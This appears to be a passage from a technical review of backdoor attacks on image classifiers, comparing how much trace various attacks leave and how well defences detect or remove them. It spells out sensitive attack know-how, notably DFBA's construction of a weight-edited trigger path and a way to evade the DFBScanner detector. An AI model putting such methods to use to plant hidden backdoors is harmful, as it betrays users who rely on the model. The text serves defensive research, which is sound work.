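The next table shows results on CIFAR-10 at a 5% poisoning rate, or 0.3% for the two adaptive attacks, which worked properly only at that rate. A higher PSNR or hash similarity means the trigger leaves a smaller trace, as does a lower value in any other column.

| Attack | PSNR (decibels) | Hash similarity | Silhouette | DSWD | UCLC | TAC | TUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
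| BadNets | 25.8 | 95.2% | 0.51 | 2.01 | 6.6 | 3.9 | 16.2 |
| Blend | 21.0 | 89.8% | 0.47 | 2.05 | 6.5 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| WaNet | 31.5 | 96.1% | 0.38 | 1.83 | 6.3 | 10.7 | 9.3 |
| BppAttack | 40.5 | 99.2% | 0.50 | 1.91 | 9.4 | 8.5 | 21.0 |
| Adap-Patch | 18.2 | 87.7% | 0.05 | 1.91 | 9.9 | 3.9 | 10.2 |
| Adap-Blend | 20.9 | 89.8% | 0.15 | 2.10 | 7.7 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| DFST | 14.0 | 88.6% | 0.52 | 2.26 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 3.7 |
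| Narcissus | 14.9 | 82.2% | 0.49 | 2.23 | 7.4 | 6.2 | 2.2 |
| Grond | 30.7 | 97.9% | 0.44 | 1.82 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| DFBA | 25.3 | 97.4% | – | 15.2 | 17.8 | 413 | 10.2 |

BppAttack changed the images least by far, typically by about 2.4 per pixel value. Yet inside the model, its poisoned images separated from clean ones almost as clearly as those with the visible BadNets patch, and it had the highest TUP. Narcissus had nearly the opposite profile, partly because Tajalli and colleagues measured the test-time images used to set off the backdoor. Its trigger changed pixel values by up to 48 in those images, compared with up to 16 in the training images.

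They then ranked all attacks on every measure within each dataset and averaged the ranks, on a scale from 0 (smallest footprint) to 1 (largest).

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Images | Features | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Data | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Blend | Data | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| WaNet | Training | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| BppAttack | Training | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
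| Adap-Patch | Data | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Adap-Blend | Data | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Narcissus | Data | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Grond | Training | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| DFST | Training | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| DFBA | Finished model | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

No attack was quiet in all three places. Grond came closest, but it requires control of training and succeeded less often than most.

The image column does not rank triggers by how visible they are to people. DFBA's trigger is a plainly visible, high-contrast patch, but it has the second-smallest image footprint because it covers few pixels. On CIFAR-10, the BadNets patch and the WaNet warp have nearly the same LPIPS scores (0.0044 and 0.0043), although participants in the WaNet test spotted patches far more easily than warps. Tajalli and colleagues acknowledge that such scores only imperfectly reflect human perception.

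### Why a failed attack looks stealthy

If a network never learns the trigger, a dog picture containing it still has features like those of other dog pictures. No channel reacts strongly to the trigger either, so the measurements look like those of a very well-hidden backdoor.

When BppAttack was tested on Imagenette, the same trigger left much larger traces at a higher poisoning rate. At a 5% rate, the attack succeeded 73.6% of the time, with a DSWD of 1.34 and a TAC of 59.2. At 0.3%, it succeeded 1% of the time, with a DSWD of 0.04 and a TAC of 0.39.

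Tajalli and colleagues therefore repeated their rankings without the weak attacks. Of 76 combinations of attack, dataset and poisoning rate, 61 succeeded at least 60% of the time and 51 at least 80%. BppAttack still had the smallest footprint in the images, Adap-Patch in the features and Grond in the weights. At the 80% threshold, though, Adap-Patch and Grond each had only one combination left, both on CIFAR-10.

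Retraining each of these two models 14 times, with three target classes, gave firmer evidence. In every run, Adap-Patch had a lower silhouette score than all 28 models with other backdoors (at most 0.20, against at least 0.37), and Grond had a lower UCLC and TUP. But DSWD did not separate Adap-Patch from the others, and TAC did not separate Grond. Their advantage therefore depends on the measure used, even among measures that all examine features or all examine weights.

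Results also depend on chance. Over five runs that differed only in their random starting point, WaNet's attack success rate on CIFAR-10 ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%, and it left smaller traces in the two runs with the weaker backdoor.

### A backdoor written into the weights

DFBA has the opposite profile from Grond. Its success rate is always 100% and it leaves no poisoned images to find, but its changes to the weights are conspicuous. *Data Free Backdoor Attacks*, by Cao, Jia and colleagues, describes an attacker who downloads a trained classifier, edits a few of its parameters and shares it again, without needing any images or training.

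The edit creates a path through the network with one neuron per layer (one filter, in a convolutional network). The first neuron acts as a switch. The attacker makes it ignore everything outside the patch where the trigger will go, and chooses the trigger to excite it as much as possible. On a scale from 0 to 1, that means white wherever the neuron's weight $w_n$ is positive and black elsewhere. The attacker then sets the neuron's constant to

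$$b = \lambda - \sum_n w_n\delta_n,$$

where $\delta_n$ are the trigger's pixel values and $\lambda$ is a small number such as 0.1. The trigger now produces an output of exactly $\lambda$. Any other patch $x$ produces zero unless $\sum_n |w_n(x_n-\delta_n)| < \lambda$, which means that it almost matches the trigger.

For example, a patch of four pixels might have weights 0.5, −0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The trigger is 1, 0, 1, 1, so its weighted sum is 1.0, and adding a constant of −0.9 gives 0.1. If the first pixel is 0.7 instead of 1, the sum drops to 0.85 and the total is −0.05, which the network replaces with zero. In each later layer, the attacker multiplies the switch's output by a constant factor. At the end, the amplified signal raises the target class's score and lowers all the others.

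Cao and colleagues report a 100% success rate on five datasets, with accuracy losses between 0.02 and 2.7 percentage points. The edit took less than a tenth of a second on a large ImageNet model.

If no image in a defender's collection activates the path, the backdoored network provably gives the same outputs and gradients for those images as it would without the path's few neurons. A defence that relies only on those outputs or gradients therefore cannot detect the backdoor, and further training on the images leaves the path unchanged.

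The proof does not cover a defender who inspects the model's weights. DFBA stands out under such inspection, with a UCLC of 17.8 on CIFAR-10, against 6.1 for a clean model, and a TAC of 413, against at most 10.7 for the other attacks in the table above. TUP did not detect it because Tajalli and colleagues averaged that measure over all channels of one layer, and a single abnormal channel barely changes the average. An abnormal reading also does not guarantee that a defender can remove the backdoor. Cao and colleagues report that DFBA survived a pruning defence based on the same bound as UCLC.

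Earlier attempts at editing weights were much cruder. In *Backdooring Convolutional Neural Networks via Targeted Weight Perturbations*, Dumford and Scheirer (2018) tried to make a face-recognition network accept one person as another by repeatedly adding random amounts to 1% of the weights in its first layer and keeping the best version. They counted an attack as successful if it produced a false match at least 40% of the time and kept accuracy otherwise within 1.5 points of the original. Only 15% of 150 impostor-target pairs met this standard, and a few hundred attempts for one pair took 12 to 18 hours. But the "trigger" was the impostor's own face, so no image was altered and no image measure could reveal the attack.

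Dumford and Scheirer suggest comparing the model file's cryptographic hash with that of a known good copy. This detects any edit if the owner has such a copy. It fails if the attacker also controls the computer that runs the check, or if the model's stored weights change legitimately.

### How far the measures agree

If stealthiness were a single property, different measures of it would rank the attacks in roughly the same order. Tajalli and colleagues tested this with rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures give the same order, −1 when the orders are opposite, and about 0 when they are unrelated. Brackets in the table show 95% confidence intervals.

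| Measures compared | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Images with images | 0.66 (0.43 to 0.80) |
| Features with features | 0.57 (0.42 to 0.65) |
| Weights with weights | 0.27 (−0.04 to 0.52) |
| Images with features | −0.11 (−0.41 to 0.24) |
| Images with weights | −0.24 (−0.41 to 0.07) |
| Features with weights | 0.35 (0.20 to 0.49) |

A small change to the image is therefore a poor guide to what a backdoor leaves inside the model. Tajalli and colleagues go further and describe a trade-off in which attacks that leave fainter traces in the images tend to leave stronger ones in the weights. The evidence for this trade-off is weaker, because the interval for images and weights includes zero and the study covers only ten attacks.

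Even two measures of the same kind can disagree for an identifiable reason. WaNet's poisoned images keep some features of their original classes and form several small clusters, which lowers the silhouette score and makes the attack look better hidden than BppAttack, at 0.38 against 0.50. The researchers added a measure, CDBI, that compares each of these clusters with the target class separately:

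$$\frac{\text{spread of the target class} + \text{spread of the cluster}}{\text{distance between their centres}},$$

averaged over the clusters. Higher values mean more overlap. By this measure the two attacks were equally well hidden, at 0.64 each.

Nearly all these measurements require the trigger or the poisoned images, which a defender normally does not have. Only UCLC can be computed from the weights alone, and it varied by about 17% between training runs. To test whether these traces matter in practice, Tajalli and colleagues ran ten defences on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette and compared the results with the measurements, adjusting for the dataset and for how well each attack worked before the defence was applied. The results of defences that reconstruct a trigger were most closely associated with the image measures, those of defences that examine features with the feature measures, and those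 of defences that prune or repair the network with the weight measures. No single measure predicted which attacks would evade all ten defences.

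## Destroying, detecting and removing invisible backdoors

Defenders need different methods depending on what they can access. A company that trains its own classifier can search the training images for poison. One that downloads a finished model usually has only the weights and some images of its own, and one that pays to use someone else's model may see only its outputs. The simplest method, which requires no detection, is to alter every incoming image slightly in the hope of destroying any trigger it contains.

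### Noise and blur

Liao and colleagues tried this on their traffic-sign network after an update with ten poisoned images per batch. They used the lattice at strength 10 and the adaptive mask at strength 6, which had worked about equally well. In one test, they added a random amount between −20 and 20 to every pixel. In another, they applied a 5-by-5 Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. Each treatment lowered clean accuracy by about 1%.

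The noise had little effect on either mask, probably because both masks cover many pixels. The noise has a standard deviation of 11.5 at a single pixel but only 0.7 when averaged over the lattice's 256 raised pixels, while the average rise is still close to 10. A network that combines evidence from the whole image can therefore still find the pattern.

Blurring cut the adaptive mask's success rate by 34.6% but hardly affected the lattice. Liao and colleagues explain that blurring damages the adaptive mask's structure, so it no longer pushes images across the decision boundary. They do not explain why the lattice survived, which is surprising because a common 5-by-5 Gaussian filter would erase its stripes and checkerboard. That filter weights neighbouring pixels in the ratio 1 : 4 : 6 : 4 : 1 along each row and column, so on a pattern that alternates between +1 and −1, the weighted sum is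 1 − 4 + 6 − 4 + 1 = 0. Only an even brightening of 2.5 would remain, which should be a poor trigger. The paper gives the filter's size but not its strength, and a weaker blur would preserve more of the pattern, so the test is weak evidence that fixed patterns resist blurring.

Neither treatment requires clean data or access to the model's weights. But an attacker who expects the blur can blur the poisoned images too, so that the network learns the blurred trigger.

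### Lossy compression

Many dataset owners compress their data anyway to make the files smaller. In their 2026 compression study, Li and colleagues compressed clean and poisoned images in the same way before training and testing. The table shows the results for ResNet-18 with a compression program that uses a neural network.

| Attack | Success on CIFAR-10 | Success on traffic signs | Success on faces | Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
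|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 93.57% |
| FTrojan | 12.53% | 30.61% | 31.16% | 92.21% |
| BppAttack | 44.17% | 42.25% | 32.73% | 88.03% |
| WaNet | 77.58% | 72.32% | 79.00% | 84.72% |

All three attacks succeed almost every time on uncompressed CIFAR-10 images. Two conventional compression formats, JPEG 2000 and BPG, weakened them about as much. Compression discards fine detail first, which is also why it disabled the checkerboard. WaNet held up better because its warp moves edges as well as changing fine detail, but on MobileNetV2, a smaller network, its success rate on CIFAR-10 was only 16.74%. Clean-label attacks were also fragile, with Narcissus succeeding 17.27% of the time on traffic signs and another clean-label attack 10.04%.

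Compression can disable the trigger without undoing the poisoning. Without its trigger, a dirty-label attack still leaves many ordinary pictures with wrong labels. This probably explains why clean accuracy fell by almost nine percentage points with WaNet and more than five with BppAttack.

Attackers can adapt if they control how the poisoned files are compressed. Li and colleagues restored most of the lost success by preserving the detail that carries the trigger. They also designed a trigger that arises from the compression itself, which succeeded at least 99.9% of the time in tests with the first compression program. A victim can respond by recompressing downloaded images as JPEGs. At a typical quality setting of 75, this reduced the restored FTrojan attack's success rate to 17.87%, but the trigger designed for compression still succeeded 89% to 96% of the time.

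### Repainting suspicious regions

Blurring and compression alter the whole image, whereas TRIM, the method in *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026), alters only the parts that seem to control the model's prediction. It needs no clean data and no access to the model beyond its predictions.

TRIM uses a general-purpose segmentation program to divide the image into regions. It skips any region larger than a quarter of the image, since that is probably the main object or the background. It replaces each remaining region in turn with plausible content and classifies the image again. If the predicted class changes, TRIM marks the region as suspicious. Finally, it replaces all the marked regions in the original image and classifies the result.

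Across five attacks on CIFAR-10, TRIM reduced the average success rate from 97.94% to 3.77%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.89% to 85.83%. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the success rate fell from 78.45% to 5.06% and clean accuracy from 81.58% to 76.81%. Five or six points of clean accuracy is a large loss if the model may not have a backdoor. TRIM can also be slow, since repainting one region with a diffusion model takes almost six seconds, compared with 0.02 seconds for a simpler method.

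Despite the paper's title, these main tests used triggers of only 3 by 3 pixels. TRIM also handled two separate triggers and a trigger split into several parts, but a trigger that changed with each input still succeeded 16.34% of the time. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy did not test WaNet, BppAttack or the 2018 masks. A faint mask covers the whole picture, so repainting a quarter of the image would leave most of the mask in place. TRIM looks promising against compact triggers, including transparent ones, but there is little reason to expect it to stop a whole-image mask.

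### Two groups within one class

Defenders who have the training data can look for the poisoned images. Liao and colleagues suggested counting the images in each class, but this requires knowing how many there should be. They also suggested clustering the network's internal features, but called this idea speculative and left it for future work. The network gives pictures of real "ahead only" signs and poisoned "no entry" signs the same label for different reasons, so their features might form two separate clusters.

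*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) uses the same intuition in a working detection method. The defender trains a network on the untrusted data, runs the training images through it and records the activations of its last hidden layer. For each class, the defender reduces these records to a few dimensions and splits them into two groups with k-means. This algorithm repeatedly assigns each image to the nearer of two centres and moves the centres until the groups stop changing.

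K-means with two centres always produces two groups, even if the class is clean, so the defender needs a way to tell whether one of them contains poisoned images. One option is to train a new network without the suspicious group and use it to classify the images left out. The new network should mostly assign genuine images to their labelled class and poisoned images to their true source class.

Clustering needs the whole training set and at least one extra training run, and it removes some clean images if the groups overlap. Guo and colleagues report that it separates poisoned images perfectly on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 when the trigger is visible, but poorly when the trigger is subtle. However, BppAttack's poisoned images formed a clearly separate group in the footprint measurements, so the trigger's visibility is not the only factor.

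Guo and colleagues also note that activation clustering applies only if poisoned images are a minority of their class. In the 2018 attacks, poisoned images could outnumber clean ones in the target class. A defender who discarded the smaller group would then remove the clean images and keep the poisoned ones.

Guo and colleagues describe another defence against clean-label attacks such as feature collision, where a poisoned image keeps its correct label but has the features of a different class. The defence compares each training image with its nearest neighbours in feature space and removes the image if most of them have a different label.

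### Spectral signatures

Spectral signatures, a method that Tran, Li and Mądry proposed in 2018, give each image a score instead of splitting the class in two. The defender finds the direction $u$ in which the features of a class vary most and scores each image by

$$\big((f(x) - \bar f)\cdot u\big)^2,$$

where $f(x)$ is the image's feature vector and $\bar f$ the class average. The defender then removes the images with the highest scores and retrains the network.

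The method works if the trigger causes more variation than the ordinary differences between pictures. Suppose 5% of a class is poisoned and the trigger moves those images' features by 10 units. This adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 10² = 4.75 to the variance in the trigger's direction. If ordinary differences cause a variance of about 3 in any direction, the trigger's direction stands out. The trigger adds only 0.19 if it moves the features by 2 units, and only 0.4 if it moves them by 10 but 0.4% of the class is poisoned, as in the smallest standard checkerboard attack on CIFAR-10. In both cases, the direction of greatest variation may reflect something harmless, such as the colour of the cars, in which case the defender removes unusual but genuine images.

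### Looking at frequencies

A defender can also examine the images before training a classifier on them. Many faint triggers add regular fine detail, which shows up in an image's Fourier spectrum. Li and colleagues trained a linear detector on these spectra to recognise the triggers from their compression study. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the detector's accuracy on triggered images and its accuracy on clean images, so guessing scores 50%.

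Detectors trained on the same kind of trigger they were tested on scored 86.9% on a coarse version of the compression trigger and 71.0% on a finer one, but only 58.7% on the restored FTrojan attack. A detector trained on the finer version scored 60.5% on the coarse one and 52.5% on FTrojan. The method doesn't directly affect clean accuracy, but the defender needs examples of the trigger or a good guess at its shape. A good guess may be enough for a pattern as regular as the 2018 lattice.

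### Reconstructing the trigger

Someone who has only the finished model can search for an input pattern that activates the backdoor. For every class $t$, Neural Cleanse looks for a pattern $p$ and a transparency mask $m$ that solve

$$\min_{m,\,p} \; \sum_x L\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot p),\, t\big) + \lambda \sum_i m_i ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel and each $m_i$ lies between 0, which leaves the pixel unchanged, and 1, which replaces it. The first term rewards patterns that switch images to class $t$, and the second penalises the area they cover. The search needs clean images and the model's gradients. If one class can be reached with an unusually small mask, Neural Cleanse flags it as the attacker's target.

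The penalty suits small patches. A solid 3-by-3-pixel patch has a mask total of 9. To brighten a pixel from 100 to 110, the mask must mix in 6.5% pure white. Doing this at every pixel of a 32-by-32 image brings the total to 66, although nobody may notice the change. A faint trigger across the whole image therefore has a large mask total in Neural Cleanse, perhaps no smaller than the totals for patterns that would switch images to the other classes.

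Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, tested Neural Cleanse on 1,200 backdoored models. Neural Cleanse detected all the backdoored digit classifiers, which had only visible patches as triggers. On CIFAR-10, traffic signs and Tiny-ImageNet, where the attacks also included BppAttack and WaNet, it detected only 53% to 70% of backdoored models and wrongly flagged 13% to 18% of clean ones.

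### A search designed for faint masks

In *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis built a detector for imperceptible triggers. It needs the trained model and clean images, but not the training set. For each pair of classes, it searches for the smallest mask that, when added to images of the source class, makes the model assign most of them to the target class. It flags the model if any pair needs an unusually small mask, and also estimates the source class, the target class and the trigger.

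This search resembles the construction of the adaptive mask but serves the opposite purpose. The adaptive mask had to be much stronger to work on a model without a backdoor, and the detector looks for this kind of difference in strength.

*Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019) reports that the detector performed far better than an earlier one on CIFAR-10 networks with a faint chessboard trigger. The newer detector takes the reciprocal of each mask's size, so a backdoored pair produces an unusually large value. The same review uses a separate detector for visible triggers, because a sticker replaces pixels instead of adding small numbers to them. A defender who doesn't know which kind of trigger to expect has to run both detectors.

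Detection leaves the model unchanged, so it does not reduce clean accuracy, but the search can take a long time because it covers every ordered pair of classes. There are 90 pairs for 10 classes, 1,806 for 43, and 999,000 for 1,000. The search also assumes that one additive mask works across many images. A warp like WaNet's does not fit that assumption well because it changes different pixels in each image.

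### Reading the last layer in a millisecond

Yu and colleagues' detector, DFBScanner, looks for backdoors without searching for triggers. It examines only the weights and constants of a model's last layer, which convert the internal features into class scores. When a network trains on a poisoned image with features $f$, each step moves the target class's weights by an amount proportional to $(1-p)f$, where $p$ is the probability the network already gives that class. Thousands of these steps can leave the class with unusual weights or an unusually large constant.

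The exact effect varies with the network and the attack, so DFBScanner can draw on 62 indicators, such as each class's average weight and the length of its weight vector. It combines some of them into one score per class and compares the pattern of scores with the average pattern for clean models. If the two differ too much, it reports a backdoor and names the highest-scoring class as the target.

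DFBScanner detected 97.17% of the backdoors in a benchmark of 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean models, and wrongly flagged 0.95% of the clean models. On the full benchmark of 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean models, it detected 97.22% of the backdoors but wrongly flagged 4.19% of the clean models, over four times the figure in the abstract. It took about a millisecond per model on an ordinary processor, while Neural Cleanse took more than six minutes for a CIFAR-10 model. It detected every model backdoored with DFBA, the attack that edits weights directly.

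DFBScanner needs no images, but Yu and colleagues chose its indicators and thresholds using 160 clean and 864 backdoored models. They also tested a version without these reference models, which looks for outliers in a collection of mostly clean models. With three backdoored models for each combination of dataset and network, this version found 51 of the 54 backdoored models and flagged no clean ones.

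Invisible triggers were not a particular weakness for DFBScanner, which was tested on attacks including WaNet, BppAttack, ISSBA and LIRA. Its results depended more on the network. On CIFAR-10, it detected every backdoored ResNet-18 but only 66% of backdoors in a small six-layer network. The standard poisoning rate was 10%, so the benchmark provides little evidence about attacks with a few dozen poisoned images. An attacker who controls training can also evade the detector by taking the last layer from a clean model and keeping it fixed. This reduced detection to 11.7% on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on traffic signs, but it also lowered clean accuracy by two to three points and attack success by eight to nine points.

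### Fine-tuning and pruning

Once a defender suspects a backdoor, the safest remedy is to retrain from scratch on trusted data. If that is impossible, the defender can try to repair the model. Routine updates on clean data make many backdoors fade, but too slowly and unreliably to rely on. Fine-pruning first removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images, on the theory that they serve only the trigger, and then fine-tunes the rest of the network. This requires access to the model's weights and a small set of clean images.

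In *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) compared this method with newer ones, including their own. A defender without the trigger cannot measure trigger-activated changes (the TAC of the footprint study), so Iwahana and colleagues estimate them from clean images.

For every class $k$, they look for the smallest shift $s$ in the final features that would make the model assign all clean images to that class:

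$$\min_s \tfrac12\|s\|_2^2 \quad \text{with} \quad (w_k-w_j)^\top(\hat x_i+s) \ge 0 \;\text{ for every image } i \text{ and every other class } j.$$

Here $\hat x_i$ is an image's feature vector and $w_k$ is the last layer's weight vector for class $k$. With only two classes, the shift is a DeepFool step in feature space. If $w_k - w_j = (3, 4)$ and the image furthest from class $k$ has a score difference of −10, the shift is $\tfrac{10}{25}(3,4) = (1.2, 1.6)$, which has length 2.

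A backdoor brings the target class closer to all images, so the target class's shift should be unusually short. In a CIFAR-10 model with WaNet, this shift was 2.91 standard deviations below the average, and the next shortest was 0.14 below. The defender then fine-tunes the model to label clean images correctly with and without the target class's shift. This teaches the network to ignore the change that the trigger causes.

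The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy in brackets. The defender had 5% of the training data, or 2,500 clean images. CLP needs no images and prunes channels that can strongly amplify their input. FT-SAM fine-tunes the network, favouring weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly.

| Attack | No defence | Fine-pruning | CLP | FT-SAM | Feature-shift method |
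|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% (93.81%) | 100% (93.68%) | 33.10% (91.30%) | 2.78% (92.85%) | 10.88% (92.03%) |
| Blended pattern | 99.91% (93.29%) | 13.96% (93.11%) | 30.46% (90.09%) | 4.50% (92.71%) | 1.69% (91.84%) |
| WaNet | 99.59% (93.41%) | 0.79% (93.35%) | 100% (10.23%) | 1.28% (92.57%) | 0.52% (92.39%) |
| LIRA | 99.98% (94.29%) | 0.24% (93.88%) | 3.86% (88.61%) | 0.50% (93.12%) | 0.11% (92.80%) |

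Fine-pruning almost completely removed the two least visible backdoors but had no effect on the one triggered by a visible patch. A backdoor with an invisible trigger is therefore not necessarily hard to remove. CLP destroyed the WaNet model's accuracy on clean inputs and left the backdoor in place.

FT-SAM did slightly better on average than the newer feature-shift method in this setting. On traffic signs, however, FT-SAM left the attack success rate at 100% for the BadNets patch and 60.78% for the blended pattern, while the feature-shift method reduced both to about 7%. The feature-shift method usually lowered clean accuracy by one to two points on CIFAR-10, but by more than five points for the BadNets patch on Tiny-ImageNet.

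Iwahana and colleagues' feature-shift method looks for an outlier class, so it assumes that the model has only one target class. If many classes are targets, none of them may stand out. IU breaks that assumption because it has a separate faint trigger for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Lin and colleagues did not test the feature-shift method on IU, but they found that fine-tuning, fine-pruning and neural attention distillation (NAD) mostly lowered IU's success rate by less than 5%. NAD fine-tunes a model to focus on the same parts of an image as a clean teacher network. Five detectors also did poorly against IU.

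### Triggers that work after the repair

Researchers usually consider a backdoor removed if the original trigger no longer works. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) argues that this test is too narrow. Many different changes to an image can produce similar features inside the model, so a repaired model may stop responding to the original trigger but still respond to others.

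To find alternatives, they averaged a network's internal features over images with and without the trigger and took the difference as the backdoor's direction. As a check, they moved the features of 100 clean images in this direction, which raised the average probability of the target class from about 7% to nearly 100%. They then searched for a change to each clean image that raised the target class's score and moved the features in the backdoor's direction. Each change could be up to 32 out of 255, about three times the usual limit in the 2018 study.

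On CIFAR-10 models repaired with NAD, the original triggers succeeded 7% to 10% of the time, about chance level for ten classes, but alternative triggers succeeded 63% to 85% of the time. After BAN, a 2024 defence that fine-tunes the model while disturbing its neurons, the rates were 8% to 21% for the original triggers and 74% to 87% for the alternatives. Even when the defender knew the exact trigger and trained the model to ignore it, alternative triggers often still worked.

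These results do not prove that the alternatives depend on the backdoor. Abad and colleagues compute a new change for each image, so the alternatives may just be adversarial examples. An ordinary targeted search that did not use the backdoor's direction succeeded on 97% to 99% of CIFAR-10 images in three of the four backdoored models, at a maximum change of 8. The main experiments do not include the same search on a model that never had a backdoor, which would be the most useful comparison. If the search succeeded just as often on that model, the repaired models would be no more vulnerable than clean ones.

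A single faint mask that worked on many images in the repaired model but not in a clean one would be much stronger evidence. Abad and colleagues leave the search for such universal triggers to future work. The detector of Xiang, Miller and Kesidis already searches for such masks, so a defender could rerun it after a repair instead of testing only the original trigger.
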